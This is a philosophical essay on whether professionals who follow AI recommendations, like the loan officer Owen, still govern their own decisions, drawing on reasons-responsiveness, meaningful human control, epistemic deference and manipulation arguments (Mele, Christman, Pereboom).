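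Responsiveness alone is not enough, since a neuroscientist could secretly stimulate someone's brain in a way that responded to reasons. The mechanism must also be the person's own. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, says that people make mechanisms their own by taking responsibility for them. Through moral education, a child comes to believe that her choices make a difference to the world and that other people may fairly resent or thank her for what she does. Fischer calls the account subjective because it depends on how she sees herself, and historical because it depends on her having come to see herself that way. Owen presumably took responsibility for his ordinary reasoning long ago, but he may not have done so for approving whatever the system recommends. He has not if, when a loan goes bad, he sincerely thinks that only the system is accountable.

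### A theory of blame, borrowed for autonomy

This is a theory of moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* defend applying it to autonomy on the ground that Fischer, Ravizza and others who share the approach suggest that people who fail the test do not really govern themselves. Knutzen's *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (2020) defends responsiveness to genuine reasons and values as an account of autonomy itself. Fischer and Ravizza require that some of the reasons a person recognises be moral ones. This requirement makes sense for deciding whom to blame, but it has no obvious place in a theory of autonomy, since people can govern themselves without a grasp of right and wrong. For Owen, the relevant reasons are those that bear on the loan.

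Susan Wolf's standard is more demanding than Fischer and Ravizza's. On her view, a responsible person must be able to form, assess and revise her values by recognising "the True and the Good". Suppose Owen learned his trade at a bank that thought market traders disreputable, and he has refused them loans ever since. He may well pass Fischer and Ravizza's test, because an observer could easily understand the pattern in his refusals. But he fails Wolf's if his training has left him unable to see that a market trader can be a good borrower. Applying Wolf's standard requires saying what is truly valuable, which Fischer and Ravizza try to avoid.

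Both theories face the Othello objection, that a badly informed person can still be the author of what he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that reasonable ignorance may free someone from blame without making anyone else the author of the act. If a borrower deceives Owen with forged accounts, the resulting mistake is still Owen's.

The encyclopedia gives two arguments for the reasons-responsive theories. The first, that doing something very poorly is not really doing it at all, is hard to believe, since a terrible driver is still driving. The second is better. Owen has authorised himself to approve sound loans, so if he approves an unsound one believing it is sound, in a sense he never authorised what he did. But the same reasoning would imply that people fail to govern themselves whenever they make an honest mistake, and nobody thinks that.

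The objection does not protect every version of Owen equally. Othello thinks constantly about his wife's fidelity, but jealousy distorts his thinking. Owen is like him if he studies the bakery's accounts and misreads them. He is not like Othello if he sees the word "approve" and clicks, because then he has not reasoned about the bakery at all.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses someone between the two. Herbert, an HR executive, rejects an applicant called April because an accredited hiring system recommends it. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds to believe it isn't. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is not responsible for the discrimination in any of three senses: he does not deserve blame, he cannot explain why it happened, and it does not express his values. That seems right about the discrimination,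 but Herbert knowingly rejected April, and on the encyclopedia's reasoning he is the ill-informed author of that rejection.

### Ten reasons to refuse the bakery

The responsiveness test holds the mechanism fixed, so its result depends on what one takes the mechanism to be. Suppose there are ten variants of the bakery's application, each with one new fact that is sufficient reason to refuse the loan. The system reads only financial records, and the new fact appears there in only the first six variants, so it recommends refusal in those and approval in the other four. The table shows the test's result under three views of what the mechanism is.

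| New fact | Owen's own deliberation | The rule "do as advised" | Owen and the system together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accounts show six months of heavy losses | Refuses | Refuses without seeing why | Refuses |
| The owner has stopped repaying two other loans | Refuses | Refuses without seeing why | Refuses |
| The owner went bankrupt last year | Refuses | Refuses without seeing why | Refuses |
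| The bakery has large debts to three other banks | Refuses | Refuses without seeing why | Refuses |
| Its payments follow a pattern typical of fraud | Approves | Refuses without seeing why | Refuses |
| Its sales figures are subtly inconsistent with its tax returns | Approves | Refuses without seeing why | Refuses |
| The owner tells Owen on the phone that she is about to close the shop | Refuses | Approves | Approves |
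| The council will demolish the building, as Owen read in the local paper | Refuses | Approves | Approves |
| The loan's guarantor has died, and Owen was at the funeral | Refuses | Approves | Approves |
| The bakery's one big customer has privately decided to leave | Approves | Approves | Approves |

If the mechanism is Owen's own deliberation, he recognises seven of the ten reasons and acts on them. The only reasons he misses are those that only a computer could spot and those that nobody has told anyone about. That is an understandable pattern, so the mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons and the approval is his own.

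If the mechanism is the rule "do as advised", Owen recognises none of the ten reasons. He refuses six times, but only because the AI advises it. Fischer and Ravizza require that the person recognise the sufficient reason and do otherwise for that reason. Owen doesn't know that the owner went bankrupt, so on this reading the approval is not his.

If the mechanism is Owen and the system together, it registers six of the ten facts and refuses because of them. This pattern is also understandable, since it covers exactly what appears in the records. The pair is therefore responsive. Yet Owen acts just as he does under the rule. The only difference is that the system's detection of the bankruptcy now counts as recognition. If the bank improved the system until it caught all ten facts, the pair would be perfectly responsive, but Owen would still see none of those facts.

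Saying that the mechanism is whatever went on in Owen that morning doesn't tell us whether it included his experience. Owen, an experienced man, glanced at a screen and clicked. His experience may have been ready to guide him if needed, as it is when a driver deep in conversation brakes for a child, or it may have played no part. To find out, we would have to ask what he would have done in the ten situations, but we were supposed to know the mechanism before asking that.

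Fischer assumes that we can tell intuitively when two decisions come from the same mechanism and when they come from different ones, at least in clear cases such as ordinary reasoning and direct stimulation of the brain. Owen's case isn't clear. Suppose he would have laughed and refused if the system had recommended lending the bakery £5 million. A generous critic will say that his rule all along was "do as advised unless it's absurd", which makes him at least slightly responsive to reasons. A severe critic will say that an absurd recommendation would have triggered a different mechanism, and that the one he actually used doesn't respond to reasons at all.

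A more promising approach is to hold fixed Owen's screen, workload and habits as they were that morning, and ask whether each fact would have reached him and stopped him. This is also a choice of mechanism, but one that he or his manager could investigate. They might find, for instance, that he remembers phone calls but never connects the local paper with his files. The bank can also change the answer. Buijsman and colleagues recommend building in "defeaters", which are signals that give the user a reason to doubt an output, such as a warning that an applicant is unlike those in the system's training data. They also recommend giving people tasks of their own, so that they are not merely correcting a machine. In a breast-cancer screening study by Dembrower and colleagues, a radiologist and an AI system each read the scans independently, so it was clear which mechanism produced the radiologist's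 judgment. The clinic called a patient back if either of them suspected cancer. Detection improved and the work took less effort.

### Blind spots

A good score over the ten situations would still leave a problem. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse his friends. He can recognise anyone's pain as a reason not to slap them, except, inexplicably, yours. He would respond properly in countless other situations, so he seems to pass the test for moderate responsiveness, although he could not have recognised the one reason that counted. Fischer and Ravizza could say that such a strange pattern fails the test, but then Tony would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he recognises her pain as a reason not to.

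One repair is to say that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise every reason of that type. Todd and Tognazzini find this plausible but insufficient, because a person might be blind to a whole type of reason. They conclude that the theory must at least require that the agent could have recognised the reason that was actually there.

Software commonly misses a whole type of reason, which people rarely do. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, a system that uses patients' medication purchases to predict whether someone asking for opioids is addicted. It counts painkillers that a patient bought for a pet. A doctor who simply follows it will fail to take the pet into account in every such case, however well the system does elsewhere. Similarly, if the council really is about to demolish the bakery, it doesn't help that Owen and the system would have detected a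 bankruptcy.

This repair suits a theory of blame better than a theory of autonomy. It would be unfair to blame Owen for missing what he could not have seen, but the example of Othello suggests that Owen might still be the author of the decision. I would not give much weight to a single blind spot. The case against Owen's authorship is stronger when no fact about the bakery could have reached him.

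### Control by a person and a machine together

Some philosophers think we should assess the person and the machine together. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics pointed out that a human supervisor is of little use if the weapon acts faster than she can follow. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the phrase into a theory in 2018 by adapting Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions. As Kozlovski explains, the "system" in this theory includes the software, its users and the rules and institutions around them.

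The first condition, tracking, adapts reasons-responsiveness by requiring the whole system to respond to the "human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Writers in this tradition use "moral reasons" broadly, to include plans, norms and intentions. The system must identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the result. Under this condition, the four missed facts at Owen's bank are a fault in the design. The bank could partly fix it by giving officers a place to record what they hear, and time to use it.

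The second condition, tracing, adapts ownership and requires at least one person to understand what the system can do and appreciate her own moral responsibility for its behaviour. After a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, people disagreed over whether to hold the test driver, the engineers, the company or the lawmakers responsible. Kozlovski says that arbitrarily naming the driver would not have satisfied tracing, because the responsible person needs suitable training and a real opportunity to act. So Owen's signature does little to satisfy tracing if he has one minute per file.

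Tracing adds something that a responsive pair lacks, a person who takes responsibility for what it does. But that person need not be Owen. If the bank's head of credit risk understands the system, knows what it misses and accepts responsibility for its lending, the bank may meet both conditions even if Owen only clicks to approve. On this theory, human beings would then control the machine, but it would not follow that the professional who signs governs his own decisions.

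The wider institution can also penalise doctors for disagreeing. Those who prescribe more than NarxCare advises may be labelled overprescribers, and some risk losing their licences. Suppose a doctor is sure that a patient needs a drug but refuses to prescribe it to protect her career. She recognises the medical reasons but acts on a good reason of another kind. The encyclopedia lists as an open question whether the reasons in a responsiveness account should include credible threats. If they do, she meets the account's test for autonomy, and the account misses what is wrong with her situation.

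Kozlovski's own objection is that reasons often fail to settle a choice. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, gave the example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither need be better, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Ruth Chang argues that in such cases a person can commit herself to one option and thereby create a new reason for it. She thinks we are most fully self-governing when we do this.

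Suppose Owen has money for one more loan and must choose between a bakery and a bookshop. They differ in many ways, and the reasons favour neither. The system ranks the bakery slightly higher, and he approves it. He had no sufficient reason to do otherwise, so he passes any test of reasons-responsiveness. Yet the choice was open, and the system's ranking settled it. If he had chosen the bookshop because he wanted the bank to support places like that, the decision would have been more distinctively his than his others that week.

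### Deferring to a better judge

Raz's work also supplies the best argument that following the rule "do as advised" can be a way of responding to reasons, though so far it has looked like a failure to do so. Linda Zagzebski later developed this argument for beliefs, and Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls it the track-record argument. If an authority reliably does better than you, you will do best by replacing your own reasons with its verdict, because mixing in your own view only brings back some of your errors.

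Suppose that in every hundred files the system makes five mistakes and Owen, working alone, makes fifteen. If he overrules the system whenever he disagrees with it, he still makes fifteen. If he always defers, the bank makes five. An officer who knows these figures and defers because of them is responding to an excellent reason, though it is a reason about the system rather than the bakery.

Lange thinks that complete replacement is a mistake, especially with AI. No authority considers everything, but a system's good record may lead people to assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account. It does not hesitate or show self-doubt when it is wrong. And a doctor who drops her own clinical reasoning in favour of an unexplained output is left with no grounds of her own. On his "total evidence" view, the output is a weighty reason that joins the user's other reasons. She should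 defer by default, but withhold or reconsider her deference in four circumstances:

1. The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
4. She has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The fourth would cover the phone call, the demolition and the funeral. If Owen followed Lange's advice and stayed alert, he and the system together would catch nine of the ten facts, compared with seven for Owen alone and six for the system alone. These situations are not a fair sample of loan applications, so the figures do not show that the system is a worse judge than Owen overall. They do show that he has options besides always obeying the system and overruling it at will. But people tend to think they know something special when they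 do not, which is why Raz's argument appeals to those who have watched experts overrule a good formula.

Lange's view suggests testing the rule "do as advised" differently, by varying the facts about the system while keeping the bakery the same. Suppose the bank's auditors reported months of bad recommendations on food businesses. Owen's deference responds to reasons if he would then start reading those files, but not if he would carry on clicking. As with Joan's resolution, passing this test may make the policy his without making each loan decision his.

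Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two ways of relying too much on a machine. In weak automation bias, people follow an automated cue without consulting contrary evidence that they could easily have checked. In strong automation bias, they follow the cue even though they have attended to such evidence. Weak automation bias is a lapse in receptivity, while the strong form looks like a lapse in reactivity, unless it is sensible deference.

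A 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues shows how strongly automated advice can influence professionals. When an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire, 75% did so, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. A recent study by Rosbach and colleagues is closer to Owen's work. Twenty-eight pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI assistance. They gave up their own assessment for a conflicting AI recommendation in only 67 of 560 assisted estimates. The switch improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one 38 times. All of these pilots and pathologists would meet Fischer and Ravizza's condition of weak reactivity, since each would surely have acted on a contrary reason in some situation. That seems a good reason to share Mele's doubts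 about the condition.

Jovchevski and colleagues don't think deference is always a failure. In one of their cases, a radiologist is sure that a lump in a patient's lung needs investigating, because it has irregular edges and he smoked heavily, but she discharges him because the system calls it benign. Her action contradicts her own belief, and on many accounts of autonomy she has stopped governing herself. Someone less sure of her own judgment, who thinks the system more reliable, may defer without any inconsistency. But if the system's errors accumulate and her trust never changes, Jovchevski and colleagues see reason to doubt that she is still exercising her capacity to revise her beliefs.

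The track-record argument has a further limit, because Lange is writing about what to believe and a loan also involves deciding what to do. A record of accurate forecasts gives Owen good reason to accept the system's estimate that the bakery has a 4% chance of default. It does not show that the system is better than he is at judging whether that risk is worth taking to keep a village's only bakery open. That judgment depends on his values, or the bank's, and there may be no track record to consult on those.

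### Sharing conclusions and sharing reasons

Owen could trust an adviser because it usually reaches the conclusions he would reach, or because it reasons from the things he cares about. In familiar cases, an adviser that only matches his conclusions may be impossible to tell apart from one that also shares his reasons. Their recommendations differ in new situations, because an adviser that approves sound loans for a bad reason will sooner or later approve an unsound one for the same reason.

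*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separates an adviser's recommendation from the reasons given for it. In the experiment, 121 people in the US and the UK completed a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisers answered each dilemma. For someone who put caring for others above achievement, one adviser recommended the party because being there shows care. Another recommended the party because it would strengthen the person's reputation. The third appealed to care but recommended staying at home, saying that friendship also means not overextending oneself. Participants chose which adviser they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision.

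People most often chose the adviser that shared their values and recommended the opposite option (40% of choices). The adviser that matched both values and decision got 31%, and the one that matched only the decision got 29%. People may want advice partly to hear a case they had not considered, made in terms they accept. That would be a good sign for reasons-responsiveness, because such an adviser gives them reasons to do otherwise. Park and colleagues note that they did not measure whether anyone reconsidered.

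The preference did not last when participants picked advisers for new tasks, such as screening job candidates or answering a hostile public comment, without seeing their advice. Between the two advisers that shared their values, choices shifted by 12.9 percentage points towards the one that had also matched their decisions, and no adviser was reliably ahead. Participants were also less willing to use any adviser as the advisers' power grew. They declined all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about which could draft a message for them to edit before sending, and 38% of choices about which could act for them. The consulting and acting choices covered the same tasks, but the drafting choices involved different situations.

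The experiment is limited evidence about Owen. It measured which adviser people would choose, not whether they followed its advice. The researchers inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire, so some participants may have preferred the other option all along. Everyday dilemmas also have no default rate by which to judge an adviser's record. Still, participants distinguished between hearing advice and letting the adviser act. That distinction is less clear in Owen's job, because he formally only receives recommendations, but 493 out of 500 take effect.

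## Two people with the same values and different pasts

Whether Owen lends to the village bakery depends partly on how much he cares about keeping village shops open. On endorsement accounts, it doesn't matter where he got that value. Fischer and Ravizza consider his past only to ask whether he has taken responsibility for the way he decides.

Alfred Mele devised a case to test whether a person's past matters to their autonomy. In his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but, after years of reflection, cares more about other things. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When he fails to persuade her, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to erase Beth's competing values and install Ann's overnight. In the morning Beth is eager to work,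 and on reflection she approves of her new life just as Ann approves of hers.

Cyr (2019), in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, tells a similar story about a student whose professor wants her to give up her hobbies. After the brainwashing, she is surprised to find that she wants to skip a camping trip and study. She weighs both options and stays to study.

Theories that consider only present attitudes have to treat Ann and Beth alike. Both want their desire to work to prevail, both think the work worth doing, and neither wants to change. Testing how they respond to reasons doesn't distinguish them either, since both would leave the office if a friend fell ill. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, calls such pairs psychological twins. He considers David Shoemaker's proposal that people under mind control always lack the present ability to reflect critically on the implanted values. Weimer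 replies that a manipulator can leave that ability intact and make the new values so central that the victim judges the rest of her life by them and seldom questions them. Ann probably treats her own values the same way.

Many philosophers still treat the two women differently. Beth had a considered view of how to live, and the dean got rid of it because he could not argue her out of it. If she spends Sunday in the office, it seems to be his decision at least as much as hers.

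### Christman's three conditions

John Christman worked out a theory to support that reaction in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). He thought it would not help to require that a person's desires fit together, even over a whole life, because a skilful manipulator could produce a whole life that fits together. He proposed looking at how each desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the resulting conditions, on which a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

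1. She did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance did not come about, or would not have come about, under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
3. Her self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman uses "minimal rationality" to mean little more than having no obvious contradictions among one's beliefs and no circular preferences. He puts no limit on what the person may want. Ann passes if she noticed herself becoming devoted to philosophy and did not mind. Beth was asleep, so her case depends on what she would have done if she had watched the brainwashers at work. She had already rejected the dean's arguments, so she would have resisted. But this assumes that she still has her old values as she watches. Once she had half of Ann's values,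 she might have encouraged the brainwashers to continue.

Mele objected that a desire can begin as a person's own and later stop being so. In his example, Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful thought to become a heroin addict so that she can study the experience at first hand. She later finds the experiment more dangerous than she realised and judges it best to get rid of the craving, but she can't. The craving still meets Christman's conditions for being hers, because they concern only how it developed. Mele therefore distinguished developing a desire autonomously from possessing it autonomously, and both from being autonomous about how it influences what one does. He proposed that a person possesses a desire autonomously only if they can shed it or do not rationally judge it best to shed it.

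He also noticed that the rationality condition applied only to reflection on how the desire developed, so a person could satisfy it and still be thoroughly irrational now. Christman wrote to him that he wanted to require present rationality as well.

In his published reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman extended the theory from desires to values, character traits and other psychological states, and admitted that two problems remained. Whether someone would have resisted may depend on irrelevant accidents, such as her mood on the day we imagine her considering the matter. People can also dislike how they acquired something they are glad to have. Christman's example is loving to play the piano but hating the techniques of the crotchety old teacher who taught him. If he resisted the lessons at the time, the 1991 test seems to imply that his love of the piano isn't his own.

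### Non-alienation

Christman's later test deals with the piano teacher case because it depends on what the person thinks of the trait, given how she acquired it, and not on what she thinks of the process. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman says that a person is autonomous with respect to a trait if she would not feel deeply alienated from it when she reflected on it in light of its history. His example is a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to the cause only because someone kidnapped and tortured her, an experience she had suppressed. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in question. Someone who thinks her upbringing was too strict, but accepts how she turned out, is not alienated.

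For Christman, a person is alienated from a trait when she feels constrained by it as if by an outside force and wants to reject it and resist its effects. It is easier to be free of alienation than to be wholehearted in Frankfurt's sense, since a person may accept her inner conflicts with some irony. Christman also requires that she be able to change the traits that alienate her, which resolves Alice's case.

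The fullest version is in his book *The Politics of Persons* (2009). It concerns a person's basic organising values and commitments, and Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes its five conditions. In paraphrase:

1. She is competent to form effective intentions on the basis of the value.
2. She has a general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives.
3. She is imagined reflecting on it at length, in a variety of conditions, in the light of an adequate description of how it came about.
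4. She would not then feel and judge that the value has no place in an acceptable story of her life.
5. No factors that distort reflection constrain this imagined reflection.

Varying the conditions reduces the role of accident, because one bad mood no longer decides the result. Quante objects that "alienated" can mean anything from mild unease to violent rejection. If mild unease defeats autonomy, the test is as demanding as the wholeheartedness it was meant to replace. If only violent rejection does, the test is too weak, since a person would fail it only when she was nearly unable to present a settled self to others. Quante prefers to presume that people are autonomous until someone gives a specific reason to doubt it.

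The new test may also no longer distinguish Ann from Beth. If Beth learned what the dean did, she might be furious with him and still be glad of the result, like the pianist with the horrid teacher. Weimer points out that her reaction depends on her present mental structure, which is the same as Ann's. If Ann would keep her values on hearing such a story about herself, so would Beth.

Christman could appeal to the last condition. He says that reflection does not count if distorting factors guarantee its result, and lists drugs, torture, intimidation and an education that severely limits the chance to raise questions. Beth's brainwashing may belong on the list, but Ann's devotion to philosophy guarantees the result of her reflection just as firmly. Anyone who calls only Beth's reflection distorted relies directly on how the two women acquired their values, and the later test was supposed to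 leave that judgment to the women themselves. A defender could instead say that if Beth would keep her new values knowing everything, they have become hers.

### Bypassing and values that a person cannot shed

Mele's own theory in *Autonomous Agents* keeps the direct appeal to the past. According to Weimer's summary, a person is compelled to have a value, and so does not possess it autonomously, if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life and, as a result, is practically unable to shed it. These capacities include rationally assessing and revising her values and identifying with values after informed, critical reflection. She is practically unable to shed a value if she can't bring about the conditions that would let her give it up and those conditions won't arise without her.

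Mele makes two exceptions. A bypass doesn't count against a person if she arranged it herself, so a smoker who pays a hypnotist to make her hate cigarettes can still own the hatred. It also doesn't count against her if she has, or once had, other values that would support the new one, unless those values are themselves unsheddable and came from bypassing she didn't request.

Beth is compelled in this sense if the new values are fixed firmly enough. Ann may be as unable to stop caring about philosophy, but nothing bypassed her capacities when she came to care about it. This is why the theory needs both parts. Martin Luther is supposed to have said he could "do no other", and a devoted father may be unable to stop loving his children, yet few people would say that their values are not their own.

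Weimer notices that the final theory no longer covers Alice. She cannot shed her craving, but she acquired it by using her capacities, so she is not compelled to have it. He would also require that a person who keeps a value be able to recognise when new information calls for reviewing it, and to act on the review. Suppose that Luther had received reliable evidence, the night before his speech, that a rebellious translator had inserted the Bible passages he relied on. If his commitment left him unable even to consider the evidence, we might begin to doubt that he still controlled that commitment.

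Mele has since changed the theory. Cyr, in *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents*, reports that Mele's 2019 book leaves unsheddable values out of his sufficient conditions for moral responsibility. A prominent example in the book is Sally, who was rather cruel as a teenager and worked hard to become one of the kindest people on Earth. One night psychologists replace her values with those of a killer. The next day she wants to kill her neighbour George, finds that the desire fits her values, and plans and commits the murder. That night, while she sleeps, the psychologists undo the change. Mele thinks she is not responsible for killing George, partly because she was responsible for the good character that had ruled out killing him. If that is right, what an intervention destroys can matter as well as what it installs. Beth also lost a way of life that she had worked out for herself.

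The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy places Christman and Mele under responsiveness to reasoning rather than in a family concerned with history. On this view, self-governing people can evaluate their motives in light of their other beliefs and desires, and adjust them accordingly. This is less demanding than responsiveness to the reasons there really are, because the reasoning may start from false beliefs. The classification makes sense, since Christman and Mele care about the past mainly because something in it may have bypassed a person's own reasoning. The borders between the families are therefore loose. Non-alienation is close to endorsement, and Fischer and Ravizza include some history in their account of owning a mechanism. History-sensitive accounts are still distinct because they allow two people with the same attitudes and abilities to differ in autonomy.

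### Frankfurt's reply and Pereboom's four cases

Frankfurt considers a person's past irrelevant to how autonomous her choices are, so he would judge Ann and Beth equally autonomous. He imagines a devil or neurologist who controls someone, in a passage quoted in Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (2011). If the controller keeps intervening, the victim is not free. But if the controller gives her a stable character and then mostly leaves it alone, Frankfurt sees no reason to deny that she "may act freely" and be morally responsible. Nobody chooses the character she starts with, and from Monday morning Beth acts on hers as consistently as Ann does.

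This is harder to accept about Sally, and several philosophers have tried to soften it. Michael McKenna holds that victims of such interventions are as responsible as anyone for what they do afterwards but, unlike other people, cannot be responsible for the characters from which they act. On this view, Beth would be responsible for going to the office on Sunday, but not for being the sort of person who goes. *Quality of will and radical value reversals* allows that a reversal might reduce blame, and proposes to explain away the intuition that it removes blame completely. Fischer has suggested that the intuition is really about autonomy, which he thinks responsibility does not require. If he is right, these cases are better evidence about self-government than about blame, which most of their inventors designed them to study.

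Derk Pereboom uses manipulation for a more radical purpose. As De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, explain, he asks us to compare four stories in which Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons:

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum deliberates, which makes his reasoning selfish enough that he decides to kill.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him in advance to reason in this way.
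3. He grew up in a selfish society that instilled the same tendencies in him.
4. He grew up in the ordinary way in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, and has the same tendencies.

In all four stories, Plum wants to be moved by the desire that moves him, and his reasoning is moderately responsive to reasons. Pereboom says that Plum is plainly not responsible in the first story and that no two neighbouring stories differ in a way that matters, so he concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth either. He thinks the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision in all four.

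McKenna accepts the links between the stories but reasons in the other direction. He argues that an open-minded person should be undecided about Plum in the fourth story, and therefore also in the first. To make this easier to accept, he points to new parents and religious converts who report radical changes they did not foresee or control. We don't usually conclude that their later decisions belong to someone else.

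Other philosophers look for a step where the argument fails. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) rejects the first step, arguing that an agent under direct manipulation does not exercise intentional agency at all. Philosophers who think manipulation undermines responsibility by bypassing a person's capacities can also answer the first story easily. They have more trouble when the manipulator does everything before the victim is born, since there are then no capacities to bypass. Mele answers that one can excuse Sally and still hold people responsible when someone designed them from the beginning.

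A rival explanation is that manipulation is bad because it subjects one person to another's will. This explains the cases of the dean and the neuroscientists, but it has trouble with Natalie, who was as sweet as Sally until an electromagnetic storm over her house changed her values in the same way. No one manipulated Natalie, yet her new desire to kill seems no more her own than Sally's is.

Pereboom's conclusion, like incompatibilism generally, does not help distinguish Ann from Beth, but his third story is useful. An adviser that changes someone by talking to her works through ordinary social contact, as the selfish society in that story does, rather than buttons. Anyone who thinks ordinary upbringing leaves people self-governing needs to explain what it has that the brainwashers' methods lack.

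### Education and indoctrination

Copp (2007), in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, observes that without the influence of family, friends and culture, we might have no values at all. He finds it ironic that the same influences can threaten autonomy. A theory of autonomy that takes a person's past into account must separate the good influences from the bad ones. Merry, in *Indoctrination, Moral Instruction, and Nonrational Beliefs*, notes that writers have been debating indoctrination for about eighty years.

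Defining indoctrination as teaching that leaves a pupil unable to think for herself is nearly circular, because thinking for oneself is close to what a theory of autonomy is meant to explain. Christman's description of a distorting education has the same problem, since it refers to chances to reach "minimally independent conclusions". Mele's account uses the idea of independence less openly, but it applies poorly to small children. They have few capacities for control over their mental lives, so the strictest sect bypasses about as many of those capacities as the most liberal nursery school does.

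One way to avoid the circle is to define bad influences as those that make a person's reasoning insensitive to the reasons there are. Another, proposed by some philosophers who stress relationships, is to define them as those that prevent her from developing the self-respect and self-trust she needs to form her own view. Both proposals identify a bad past by its effect on present abilities. By either standard, the dean's influence was not bad, because Beth reasons as well as Ann and trusts herself as much.

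Christman would let the person judge whether the process that formed her choices undermines her autonomy. He says he can imagine someone autonomously wanting her choices to be formed by any process that others describe as subverting autonomy. This avoids the need for a list of bad influences, but it relies on her opinion of a process that may have shaped her opinions.

### How laypeople judge manipulated agents

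These arguments depend heavily on reactions to strange stories. Reviewing Mele's *Manipulated Agents* (2019) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one critic saw a general problem with giving definitions while relying on readers' intuitions. Experiments can at least show whether people outside philosophy share those intuitions.

Sripada recruited 240 people online to read about Bill, who calmly decides to kill a woman called Mrs White and afterwards wholeheartedly endorses the killing. In both versions of the story, a scientist called Dr Z had planned to raise an orphan who would grow up to kill her. Half the participants read that Dr Z raised Bill and secretly carried out the plan. The other half read that a different family adopted Bill at the last minute and that he came to hate Mrs White by chance. In the first group, 36% agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with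 91% in the second.

To explain the difference, Sripada also asked whether Bill had acted on false or limited information, and whether the killing reflected the person he was deep down. People who thought that Bill was misinformed, or that the killing did not reflect who he was, tended to deny that he acted freely. In the statistical model, these two judgments accounted for 82% of the effect, and the manipulation made no significant difference beyond them. Sripada then gave another 120 people the manipulation story with an added paragraph saying that Bill had learned right from wrong, knew the truth about Mrs White and had core values that permitted killing her. This time 66% said that he acted of his own free will.

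Sripada concludes that people care about damage to someone's mind and not about where his values came from, which would support Frankfurt's view. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. The 66% is still significantly below 91%. One question about Bill's deeper self was whether he killed "only because Dr. Z wanted him to", which is close to asking whether the manipulation happened. People who agreed may have been judging Bill's history rather than reporting damage to his mind. Björnsson, in *Outsourcing the deep self*, also rejects the idea that conflict with a deeper self explains away the reaction.

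Bill's case is also a poor substitute for Beth's, because Dr Z had him from infancy and there was no earlier character to erase. According to Cyr's review, most participants in experiments on cases more like Sally's seem to share Mele's judgment that the manipulated agent is not responsible. People may treat design from birth differently. In *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, Cova found that lay judgments about agents designed before birth do not support the argument that philosophers build on them.

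Other studies suggest that people react to factors that none of the theories' conditions include. In *Manipulating Morality*, participants blamed a person less when a third party had intentionally created the constraint on him than when the same constraint arose unintentionally. *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect* compares Katie, the only person in her universe whose upbringing determines what she does, with a counterpart in a universe where this is true of everyone. Participants judged agents significantly less free and less responsible when they were the only ones manipulated. Yet Katie's past could be the same as her counterpart's. If people judge AI advice in the same way, they may worry about it less once everyone takes it, even though nobody will have become more self-governing.

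### An adviser that changes someone by talking

Suppose Ann and Beth have a colleague, Clara, who starts with Beth's old values. From January to June she talks most evenings with an AI system that meets the five conditions for manipulation-free counsel. They discuss her unfinished book, how many working years she has left, and what she gets from her choir. By June she has Ann's values. Nobody planned the change, and she approves of it.

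Clara largely meets Mele's conditions. She considered the system's arguments, rejected some and acted on others, so the change did not bypass her capacities. Even if she can no longer shed her devotion to philosophy, she is in Luther's position and not Beth's. But the system can discuss the book at any hour and cannot sing with her, so its availability alone may make her think of philosophy more often than of the choir. That influence could bypass her judgment although everything the system told her was true and relevant. Mele's conditions don't specify how much of a change must come about in this way before the value counts as compelled.

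If autonomy depends on not being subject to another's will, Clara is clearly autonomous, because neither the system nor its makers were trying to turn her into Ann. But bypassing can happen without anyone aiming at it, as Natalie's storm illustrates.

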